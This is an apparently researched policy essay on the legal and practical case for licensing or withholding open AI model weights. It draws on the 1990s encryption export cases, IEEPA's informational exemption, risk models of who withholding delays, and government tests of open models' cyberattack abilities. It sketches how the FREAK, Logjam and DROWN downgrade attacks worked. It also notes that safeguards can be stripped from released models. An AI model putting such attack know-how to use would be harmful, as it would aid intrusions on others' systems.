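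Daniel Bernstein had more success in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The export rules restricted ciphers but not hash functions, a common kind of program, and Snuffle showed how to build a cipher around one. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code and, at first, the paper that explained it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the Commerce Department's rules because they treated encryption differently from other software.

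The Ninth Circuit upheld that result in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* in May 1999, by two votes to one and on narrower grounds. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as economists use graphs, and objected that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion over scientific expression without adequate safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. The majority also saw signs that people in the field were censoring themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing office.

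The government argued that it cared only about what the software did. The majority replied that expression doesn't lose its protection just because it also does something. Judge T.G. Nelson disagreed, arguing that exporting encryption code is more like conduct than speech because few people can read the code and most who get it just want to use it. That description fits model weights very well, whether or not it fits source code.

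The majority held that it did not matter that the rules covered only exports, because the rules counted posting on sites that foreigners could reach as an export. The same reasoning would apply to a licence requirement for uploading weights. Such a requirement would burden a developer's American audience as much as the foreign one.

Bernstein's victory is not a precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion on September 30, 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The government settled before that panel could rule, according to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

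The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Commerce let him export a printed chapter containing such code but said an electronic copy of the same text would need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and said courts should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule would reduce them. The court didn't decide whether the government had shown this. Commerce had just relaxed the rules, so the court sent the case back for a lower court to consider the new version.

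These cases left open whether national security could justify requiring a license to publish code. In Bernstein's case, the government never argued that publication would put the country in immediate danger, which is the main exception to the rule against prior restraints. The Ninth Circuit also did not decide whether machine-readable object code is protected. Courts can also restrict code that counts as speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

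### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that weights are generally not speech. A programmer can read source code and learn how the program works, but even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at billions of weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. He compares weights to object code, which courts have avoided treating as protected expression since the first Bernstein ruling.

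He also relies on an old objection to the Junger ruling by Orin Kerr, a law professor. The Sixth Circuit protected code because it conveys ideas about programming. Kerr's objection is that an object always conveys information about itself. Handing someone a new padlock is the best way to explain it, for example, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. A test that protected everything informative would therefore protect nearly everything.

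One reply is that weights are scientific data. Rozenshtein accepts that data may be protected, but argues that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something. This seems right for a commercial release such as Kimi K3. It is less convincing for a small model that a researcher trains and publishes to show colleagues how a certain behaviour arises inside a network. The weights are then what the researcher is studying, and colleagues need them to check the finding. The Ninth Circuit relied on testimony about how cryptographers use source code, and AI researchers could offer similar testimony about some models.

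Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, restricting weights might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as banning the sale of a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code isn't speech. He thinks this rarely matters because most people use models through hosted services. That argument was more persuasive in April 2024 than it has been since June 2026, when a government letter led a company to switch off two hosted models for everyone. Second, a developer who releases weights as a protest, for instance against AI regulation, could claim First Amendment protection. The government could still win by showing that the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing the message and is no broader than necessary.

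Other lawyers think models have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. One essay in Lawfare argues that language models are made from expression and model it, so they have a clear claim to be "pure speech", which the government can restrict only for the most compelling reasons, though it concedes that this is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's output isn't well understood as one person communicating with another. For example, a chatbot can offer an opinion about the Beatles that its user and everyone at the company behind it reject. But the essay doesn't claim that weights raise no First Amendment issues.

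Mark and Scher doubt that the First Amendment protects weights, but they think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model. They also describe secrecy rules for AI research as a classic prior restraint. If they are right, a government would have a stronger legal case for stopping a laboratory from publishing its weights than for stopping it from publishing a paper on how it trained them, even though a well-equipped foreign laboratory might learn more from the paper.

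A court would need a suitable case to settle any of this. After the June directive, the policy writer Dean Ball asked which facts would best show that making, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the laboratories could sue. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes him calling for lawyers to move beyond the slogan that code is speech. An academic with a small, well-documented model would probably make a better plaintiff than a company releasing a commercial product. But a court could limit its ruling to research, so the academic's victory might not help the company much.

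### What safeguards a licence for weights would need

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible because if officials assume that weights aren't speech and a court later disagrees, the court could strike down the whole system at once, perhaps just as the government is trying to stop a dangerous release.

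The Bernstein opinion gives an idea of what those protections would be, although it no longer binds anyone. It applied a test from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under that test:

- officials can hold up publication only for a short, fixed period;
- the applicant can get a prompt decision from a court;
- the censor has to go to court to stop publication and prove its case there.

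Judges have disagreed about whether the third condition applies to every licensing scheme. The Ninth Circuit also wanted clear limits on official discretion, because it thought that without them an official could justify any refusal and judicial review would mean little.

The present export system would do badly on this test. The 2018 export control statute still exempts licensing decisions from the ordinary process for challenging agencies in court, though constitutional claims remain possible. BIS can send an "is informed" letter because an official judges a risk unacceptable, and it may tell the recipient little about why. If BIS used such a letter to stop a researcher from posting weights, the legal problem would look much like the one in Bernstein.

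A scheme that met the test might require a laboratory to submit its model, give officials 30 days to test it against published criteria, and let the release go ahead unless the government persuaded a judge to block it. This would answer part of the objection that licensing amounts to a ban, because an understaffed office could no longer stop a release by failing to reply. It would also be riskier, because 30 days may be too short to find out whether a model helps someone build a weapon, and a release by default cannot be undone. Congress could allow an extension when testers find something specific, but an extension that officials could renew indefinitely would bring back the flaw the Ninth Circuit identified.

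The government's burden of proof matters even more. If weights get full protection, the standard the Ninth Circuit described requires proof that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government could prove that for almost no model, because most concerns about open weights are about probabilities, such as a model raising the chance that some unknown group succeeds at an attack in the next few years. Under the looser standard in Junger, the government would have a realistic chance if it had strong test results. But it would also have to show that the rule would help, and a developer could point to foreign models that anyone can already download.

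In the 1990s Commerce exempted other software that was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already sold abroad, but denied those exemptions to encryption. The district court struck down the rules because of this unequal treatment. If weights were removed from the published exclusion, publishing them would require a licence while publishing other software would not, which would invite the same argument. The government would need to explain why weights are different, which it could probably do better for a model that finds software vulnerabilities on its own than for models in general.

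### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA, the main sanctions law, lets the president restrict transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency. The president can't use those powers, even indirectly, to stop the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover any format or means of transmission. The statute's examples include films, tapes, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds. Software and model weights are not among them, but the list is not exhaustive.

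The exemption limits export controls as well as sanctions. After the old export statute lapsed, presidents in the 1990s kept its rules in force under IEEPA, and Clinton's encryption order also relied on IEEPA. The California district court nonetheless found no basis for a challenge under IEEPA, so Bernstein had to win on constitutional grounds. The regulations now rest mainly on the 2018 export control statute, which also bars controls on exports that IEEPA exempts. A developer could therefore raise the exemption against a BIS licence requirement for weights. But the exemption does not cover certain items controlled for export on security grounds, and the government would argue that weights are among them.

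The exemption could be a more serious obstacle to an emergency order against Chinese models, one of the ideas officials discussed in July 2026. If the president barred Americans from downloading Kimi K3, a startup that wanted the file would argue that it is digital information, that it is available free of charge, and that Congress protected imports in any format. In 2020 two federal judges accepted a similar argument and blocked emergency restrictions on TikTok because they would have interfered with the videos and other material that users exchange. The next administration withdrew the orders before an appeals court ruled.

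Model weights are a harder case than TikTok videos, which are plainly informational, because people use a model to produce text and code. The government would argue that Congress meant to protect the exchange of ideas, and that a CD-ROM of encyclopedia articles is different from a file that runs a cyberattack. Treasury's Iran sanctions rules partly support that argument, since they don't extend the exemption for informational materials to exports of software subject to the export regulations. But published weights aren't subject to those regulations, so that limit wouldn't apply to them.

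The exception for items controlled on security grounds covers only exports. A president might therefore face a bigger statutory obstacle in using emergency powers to block imports of Chinese weights than to block exports of American ones. No court seems to have decided whether weights qualify as informational. Importers have a reasonable argument from the statute's text that they do. It is probably stronger than the claim that weights are speech, because a file can be informational without expressing anyone's ideas. The argument would be weaker for a hosted Chinese service, where the customer pays a foreign company to run the model.

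### Foreign products and the weaknesses left behind

The encryption controls did not keep strong encryption away from foreigners who looked for it. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University reported 805 products with encryption made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. A foreign bank that couldn't buy an American product could buy one of these, or use the encryption program PGP. Enthusiasts exported a later version of PGP legally by printing its source code in books, shipping them to Europe and scanning the pages.

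The controls did affect people who relied on the encryption built into their browser. Millions of connections had weaker protection than the software could have provided, and intelligence agencies may have benefited. Nobody outside those agencies can say how much they learned from traffic encrypted with 40-bit keys that they would otherwise have missed, so the policy's main security benefit doesn't appear in the public record.

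The harms are better documented, because export-grade encryption stayed in software long after 2000. Companies had built servers that could use either strong or export-grade encryption, depending on what the visitor's browser supported. When the rules changed, many left the weaker option in place. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found three ways to exploit it and scanned the web to see how many servers were exposed. HTTPS, in the table below, is the encrypted form of ordinary web traffic.

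| Attack | Disclosed | What remained from the export era | Share exposed at disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 512-bit RSA keys | About 37% of HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trusted |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman key exchange | 8.4% of the top million web domains |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 40-bit ciphers in an obsolete protocol, SSLv2 | 33% of all HTTPS servers |

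In the FREAK attack, a browser requests strong encryption from a server, and an attacker on the same network changes the request to one for export-grade encryption. The server answers with a 512-bit key, and a browser with a particular bug accepts it. The attacker must then factor the key, which in 2015 took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key until they were restarted, so an attacker who had factored it once could read or alter other visitors' traffic as well.

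Logjam used the same trick on a different method of agreeing keys. The flaw was in the protocol itself, so the attack didn't need a bug in the browser. Most of the vulnerable servers shared a single large prime number, and after a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. DROWN let an attacker record a modern, strongly encrypted connection and later decrypt it by exploiting a server's support for an obsolete protocol. A website could be exposed because its owner had used the same key on a forgotten mail server that still supported that protocol.

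The percentages aren't directly comparable because each scan counted a different group of servers. They also measure exposure, and there seems to be no public evidence that criminals used any of the three attacks widely. Software makers share the blame for keeping options that nobody had needed for 15 years. But they had added those options to comply with the export rules, and the people exposed in 2015 included Americans, whom the rules were supposed to protect.

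### How well the comparison fits open weights

Opponents of controls on open weights often cite this history, and some of it supports them. The government tried to license a file that people could copy at almost no cost, failed to keep it from foreigners who wanted it, and made its own citizens less secure. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether restricting open models is more like restricting exports of nuclear weapons or more like the bans on public-key cryptography, which now underpins online banking and commerce. The paper doesn't choose between them. Open models differ enough from both technologies that neither comparison settles the question.

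Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A criminal can hide messages with a cipher but can't use it to break into a hospital's computers. Encryption harmed the government indirectly, by preventing it from reading some things it wanted to read. A capable AI model can help its user find flaws in someone else's systems and write code to exploit them. It can also help defenders such as the hospital find those flaws first, but a government still has a better reason to worry about releasing one than it had about PGP.

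The FREAK, Logjam and DROWN attacks are poor evidence against withholding weights. They happened because companies shipped deliberately weakened products that stayed in use. A laboratory that keeps its weights private leaves no weakened product behind, and people abroad use another model or do without. The attacks are more relevant to a rule that would let developers publish only a degraded version of a model, such as one trained to be bad at finding vulnerabilities. Companies might build that version into their security tools, keep it for years and miss flaws that a better model would have caught.

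Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software was, but far harder to create. One graduate student wrote Snuffle, and its source code fits on four printed pages. At 5,000 numbers to a page, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 560 million pages, so exporting a large model in print is impractical. More importantly, training one takes scarce chips, large datasets and skilled staff, as CSIS notes. Only a few organisations can do it, whereas hundreds of foreign companies were already making encryption products in 1999. This is the best reason to think that controls on weights could work where controls on encryption failed. But they would work only if every organisation able to train such a model kept its weights private, because any one that published them would make them available to everyone.

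The two policies also need to affect different people. An agency that collects foreign communications benefits when most people use weak encryption by default, even if careful targets find something better. A policy against misuse of AI has to stop the few people who intend serious harm, and some of them will look for another model. The encryption controls had more influence on people who accepted the default than on those determined to find stronger encryption. Controls on weights could still stop attackers who lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere, but the history of encryption gives little reason to expect them to stop the rest.

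## Models of who is delayed when weights are withheld

Withholding a model's weights slows down only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. If people attacking computer systems find substitutes faster than the people defending them, a restriction may delay the defenders more. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the most detailed account of when this happens. Commey finds that either withholding or release can be the better policy, depending on quantities that nobody has measured. With his illustrative rates, release helps defenders slightly more than it helps sophisticated attackers, but a fairly small amount of extra harm by amateurs would cancel that advantage.

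### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. For example, a model that describes a dangerous virus adds little if anyone can find the same description on the internet. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing the misuse of open models in six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
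2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models let non-experts make them easily and users could get around any guardrails. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and relied partly on a lack of evidence that attackers had used open models successfully, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

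The marginal-risk method has lasted better. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to evaluate openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped write, uses it to decide how much testing a release needs. A model that outperforms the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get a simplified evaluation.

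The answer depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, refer to risk relative to competitors' models. Each company can then truthfully say that its own release adds little, while the total risk keeps growing. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk of some attack by 5% over the one before, together they raise it by 63%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they are comparing a model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

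An export licensing office would face the same choice. It could approve all ten releases if it compared each new model with the best open one already published, but if it used the technology of 2023 as its baseline, it might refuse a model that adds nothing to what people can download from a foreign laboratory.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also doesn't estimate how long a restriction would delay anyone.

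### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked this question about AI research in general in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote after OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model in 2019 but withheld the full weights for 264 days. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw often leads someone to fix it.

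Shevlane and Dafoe thought publishing flaws worked for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. They argued that AI misuse is often more like the master key case, because it exploits habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publication protects people less in AI than in computer security. That seems right for voice cloning, but a model that finds software flaws is much closer to the computer security case.

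They asked which attackers would get the knowledge anyway and which could use it. They place the attackers who gain most from publication in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For model weights this zone can be very wide, because few organisations can train a leading model but many more can run one.

They also rejected the excuse that someone else will publish soon, and wanted researchers to ask themselves what they would want the whole field to decide. Özcan and colleagues describe the problem this advice is meant to address, which is that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The US government can follow the advice only in part when it writes an export rule. It can bind every American developer, so it shouldn't excuse one because the others would publish, but it has to take what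 Chinese laboratories publish as given because it can't bind them.

### What release adds to each group

Commey uses a rate to represent who would get the capability anyway. He divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunists act mainly when access is easy and cheap. Defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software and systems, often with few resources.

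In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time while a developer withholds the weights. Each group has a constant rate, λ, so its chance of finding a substitute in the coming week does not depend on how long it has been looking, and its average wait is 1/λ. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

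The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If release immediately gives the group a useful capability of size *q*, then the amount it adds to the group's expected capability at time *t* is:

*q* × e^(−λt)

The table below works this out for one year, with *q* set to 1 for everyone.

| Group | Rate (λ) | Chance of having a substitute after a year without release | What release adds |
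|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | About 0 | About 0% | About 1.0 |

Releasing a model's weights helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries because defenders are slower to find substitutes. But it helps opportunists most, because they had no substitute.

Commey weights each group's gain by the protection or harm that a unit of capability produces in that group's hands. Release is worthwhile if the defenders' weighted gain is larger than the weighted gains of both groups of attackers plus any loss that arises because nobody can recall the model weights. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated adversaries' hands, so that both groups' gains have a weight of 1. The defenders' lead is then 0.50 minus 0.39, or 0.11, and release is worthwhile only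 if opportunist harm and irreversible loss together come to less than that. Even with no irreversible loss, opportunists as a group would have to do less than about a ninth as much harm per unit of capability as sophisticated adversaries.

Changing the time horizon doesn't increase the lead much. With these rates, it peaks at about 0.11 after roughly 15 months and is only 0.05 after three months. In Commey's baseline, adversaries also gain more from the model than defenders do (*q* is 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders), which cuts the lead at one year to about 0.05.

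The adversaries' rate makes a much larger difference. If they found a substitute in three months on average, release would add only 0.02 to their expected capability at one year, and the defenders' lead would be 0.48. Release can also help adversaries more than defenders. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries do, and release adds 0.82 to adversaries' expected capability and only 0.22 to defenders'. This case is plausible where the defender is a large technology company with its own AI researchers.

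The figure of 1.0 for opportunists is probably too high for the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which few amateurs have. Tse and colleagues expect the largest models to help mainly well-resourced attackers, but they warn that a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Opportunists may also have other open models, in which case their rate isn't zero.

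### When release overtakes control

Commey also measures access over the whole future, counting later years less. At his discount rate of 35% a year, someone who has the capability from the first day gets 2.86 discounted years of access. Under restriction, sophisticated adversaries get 2.09 and defenders 1.90. Restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders whenever they find substitutes faster. That alone doesn't make release better, because release gives everyone, including opportunists, the full 2.86.

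He then asks how fast adversaries must be for release to do better than restriction. In a simplified version, where harm is proportional to capability, he varies only the adversaries' rate. As the rate rises, restriction prevents less of the harm they do, so its advantage over release shrinks.

The threshold depends on a fraction, θ. The top of the fraction is how much worse release would be than control if adversaries could never find a substitute. The bottom is the total discounted harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. With a discount rate of ρ, release overtakes control when the adversaries' rate exceeds:

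ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

If θ is 0.75, the threshold is 1.05 a year, so release is better if adversaries need less than about 11 months on average. If θ is 0.9, the limit is less than four months. If θ is 1 or more, release is never better than control, because opportunists and irreversible losses do too much damage however fast the adversaries are. If θ is zero or less, release is at least as good as control at any adversary speed. The threshold falls when defenders gain more protection from working in large numbers, provided that release reaches enough of them.

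In the extreme case, an adversary already has an equivalent model. Withholding another one doesn't reduce what that adversary can do, but it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Control then makes sense only if preventing irreversible losses and misuse by other people outweighs the protection and other benefits given up.

### Head starts for defenders

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later. Commey points out that this gives them an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability that they manage it is:

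μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average to deploy, so a three-month window succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year window 70%. If defenders needed two years on average and adversaries only three months, a one-year window would succeed 11% of the time, and an endless one would do hardly any better. A year's head start therefore helps defenders very little unless they can use it quickly.

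Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about head starts. They model a race over software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides a better AI model speeds up both, but the defender still has more steps to complete.

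In their calculations, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks by about a quarter and left defenders' losses almost unchanged. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early returned the frequency to roughly its original level. When they varied their estimates of what each AI model could do, giving defenders some head start was the best policy in at least 80% of runs for every new model they considered.

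But the attackers in this game stay one generation behind until the developer publishes. They can't steal the new model, distil it or download a foreign equivalent, which is how a head start fails in Commey's version. Landolt and colleagues also took their capability estimates from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. For both reasons, their figure of 24 weeks is a weak guide to policy. Their point about the extra steps is stronger, and Commey finds something similar when he adds a delay between publication and effective use. In his baseline, immediate release with safeguards then beats a head start only if defenders can use the model effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries can.

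A licence with a fixed delay could give defenders a head start, but only if developers granted them access during the delay.

### Each of four policies can be best

Commey's fuller calculation compares four policies. It includes the wider benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, and treats large gaps between attackers and defenders as disproportionately harmful. He tested 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Higher scores in the table are better.

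| Policy | Score in the baseline | Share of combinations in which it was best | Where it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | Severe opportunistic misuse and slow adversaries |
| Head start for defenders, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | High misuse, but valuable broad access for defenders |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | Moderate misuse and productive defenders |
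| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | Very low misuse |

The shares depend on which values he chose to test, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. The 43.6% is therefore weak evidence for open release, since it mostly reflects his choice of ranges. The head start's lead in the baseline is also small, and its best length, 1.72 years, is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

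The speed of sophisticated adversaries matters less here than the debate about China might suggest, and less than either opportunistic misuse or the size of openness's other benefits. The share for controlled access falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for adversaries' speed, while it rises from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters of the range for opportunistic misuse.

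Safeguards may deter opportunists even though sophisticated users remove them. The baseline assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. If copies without safeguards spread as easily as Tse and colleagues fear, the 62% figure would be too high and safeguarded release would have less of an advantage.

### What is assumed and what could be measured

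Commey presents every number in his baseline as an illustrative assumption. A few of them are partly value judgements, such as how much to discount future harm. He lists six quantities that researchers still need to measure:

- how long sophisticated actors take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them;
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection;
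- how many attackers only public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra protection comes from wider participation, and whether capability converts more cheaply into attack or defence;
- how often hosted services block legitimate defensive work, and how long an exemption takes.

Defenders and hosting companies could record much of this from now on. The fourth input is probably the hardest to measure, because it requires knowing what attackers would have done without the model, and it is also among those that affect the ranking most. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes the extra risk of open models over closed ones as unclear. Capability tests and the measured lag between closed and open models are relevant, but neither gives the rates directly. For example, an equivalent open model may exist for months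 before a small hospital can run it.

This framework also simplifies by treating a substitute as either adequate or useless. A real attacker might get most of the capability immediately from an older model and the rest a year later. Treating that attacker as having no substitute would exaggerate how much capability release adds.

### The displacement argument

Gomes argues that restricting open weights may move risk elsewhere without reducing it. He expects that, without a supervised alternative, people will use AI through informal channels, countries will depend more on foreign cloud services, and demand will move to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI.

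His evidence shows that people evade restrictions on AI, but most of it concerns other kinds of restriction. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers can buy chips that are on sale somewhere, but there is no equivalent market for weights that a developer has never released, though someone might steal them. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those tools were banned only at work and remained available to everyone else. The growth of open models on Hugging Face, which he also cites, happened while publishing them was legal, so it doesn't show what people would do under a restriction.

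The claim about visibility is also weaker for open weights than for hosted services. Nobody monitors a person who runs a downloaded American model at home, so no visibility is lost if they switch to a Chinese one. If they switch to a hosted American service instead, the provider can see more than before. Visibility would fall mainly if customers who run open models on American clouds moved to hosts abroad.

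Gomes is more convincing on the dependence of governments that can't train their own models, though switching from American to Chinese weights would mainly change whom they depend on. A proper test would compare what people used before and after a restriction on weights. The United States has never imposed such a restriction, and the June 2026 directive applied to two hosted models for 18 days.

### What this means for an export rule

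Commey analyses a decision about one model. An export rule would cover every American model above some level, probably for years, and no foreign ones. That would change the rates at which groups find substitutes, since one way to find a substitute is to wait for another company's release. If most strong open models came from American companies, stopping them all would delay every group for longer than withholding a single model would. The delay would be much shorter if most came from China.

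A foreign release also reaches everyone on the same day, so it can be added to the worked example. If a comparable foreign open model appears once a year on average, whatever the United States does, the gains from an American release after one year all shrink by the same proportion, to 0.14 for sophisticated adversaries, 0.18 for defenders and 0.37 for opportunists. The harm and the protection both shrink, but leaving aside irreversible loss, whichever was larger before is still larger. So the argument that China will publish anyway is a good reason to think an American restriction would achieve little, but it doesn't show that an American release would be safe.

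An export rule would also burden some defenders more than others. An American developer could still give weights privately to an American hospital or software company, subject to the rules on foreign staff. But a volunteer in Brazil who maintains software the hospital uses would need a licence or a substitute model. Treating defenders as one group obscures this difference, which matters because American security depends partly on people abroad.

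None of these calculations covers competition between countries, so they can't predict whether a rule would push users towards Chinese models, or whether Chinese laboratories would publish more or less in response. They do suggest that a supporter of the rule needs to show both that the model would let amateurs do serious harm they couldn't do otherwise and that no foreign laboratory is about to publish an equivalent. Evidence that a hostile state wants the model would be much weaker support for the rule.

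## Tests of what open-weight models can add to an attack

The best open-weight models can now break into a simulated company network without human help, although they usually fail. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and was well behind the leading closed models. By December its successor had caught up with a closed model from June, but OpenAI's newest closed models had by then broken into a harder network that neither of those two models could. There is less evidence on biology, because the main trials comparing people with and without a model's help have used closed models.

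Researchers test capability by giving a model a task and seeing how far it gets by itself. To measure uplift, they give a model to some people and not to others, then compare how well the two groups do. Both methods help estimate how much a release would benefit someone who has nothing comparable, a quantity Commey had to assume. They don't measure how long that person would take to find a substitute.

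### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together in the days before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model can earn credit for 16 milestones, ranging from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution (making the target run any code the attacker chooses).

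The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In each attempt, a model may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at cyber tasks. The closed models' average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

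| Measure | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited as far as arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 could score 32% on ExploitBench without achieving arbitrary code execution because the test gives partial credit. If all 16 milestones were available for every flaw, it reached about 210 of 656 milestones. A novice can do little with a program that crashes, but an expert might be able to turn a partial exploit into a working one. The test doesn't measure what a model and an expert can do together.

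The one complete attack on the network is more worrying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A real attacker would first have to get that access, perhaps with a stolen password. The simulated network also has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alerts, and contains a route that its designers put there on purpose. The lack of defenders probably matters a good deal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, observed in March 2026 that AI models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

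Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in about 15% of ten-attempt tests. The average number of steps is a better guide because it also counts failed attempts, and Kimi K3 was far behind on that measure.

The tests favored the closed models because the testers had switched off the outer safeguards, such as request filters, that developers add for public use. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but it exaggerates the difference in what an ordinary attacker could get from them. Someone using the public version of a closed model has to get past those filters, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

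Moonshot's hosting arrangements meant the testers could run only some of their usual tests, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. ExploitBench scores also vary with the setup. GLM-5.2's score was 24%, but CAISI had given it 21.4% two weeks earlier. Differences of that size could account for part of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2, though Kimi K3 also led on the network test. They are too small to explain the 44-point gap to the closed models.

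### Short tasks, long attacks and cost

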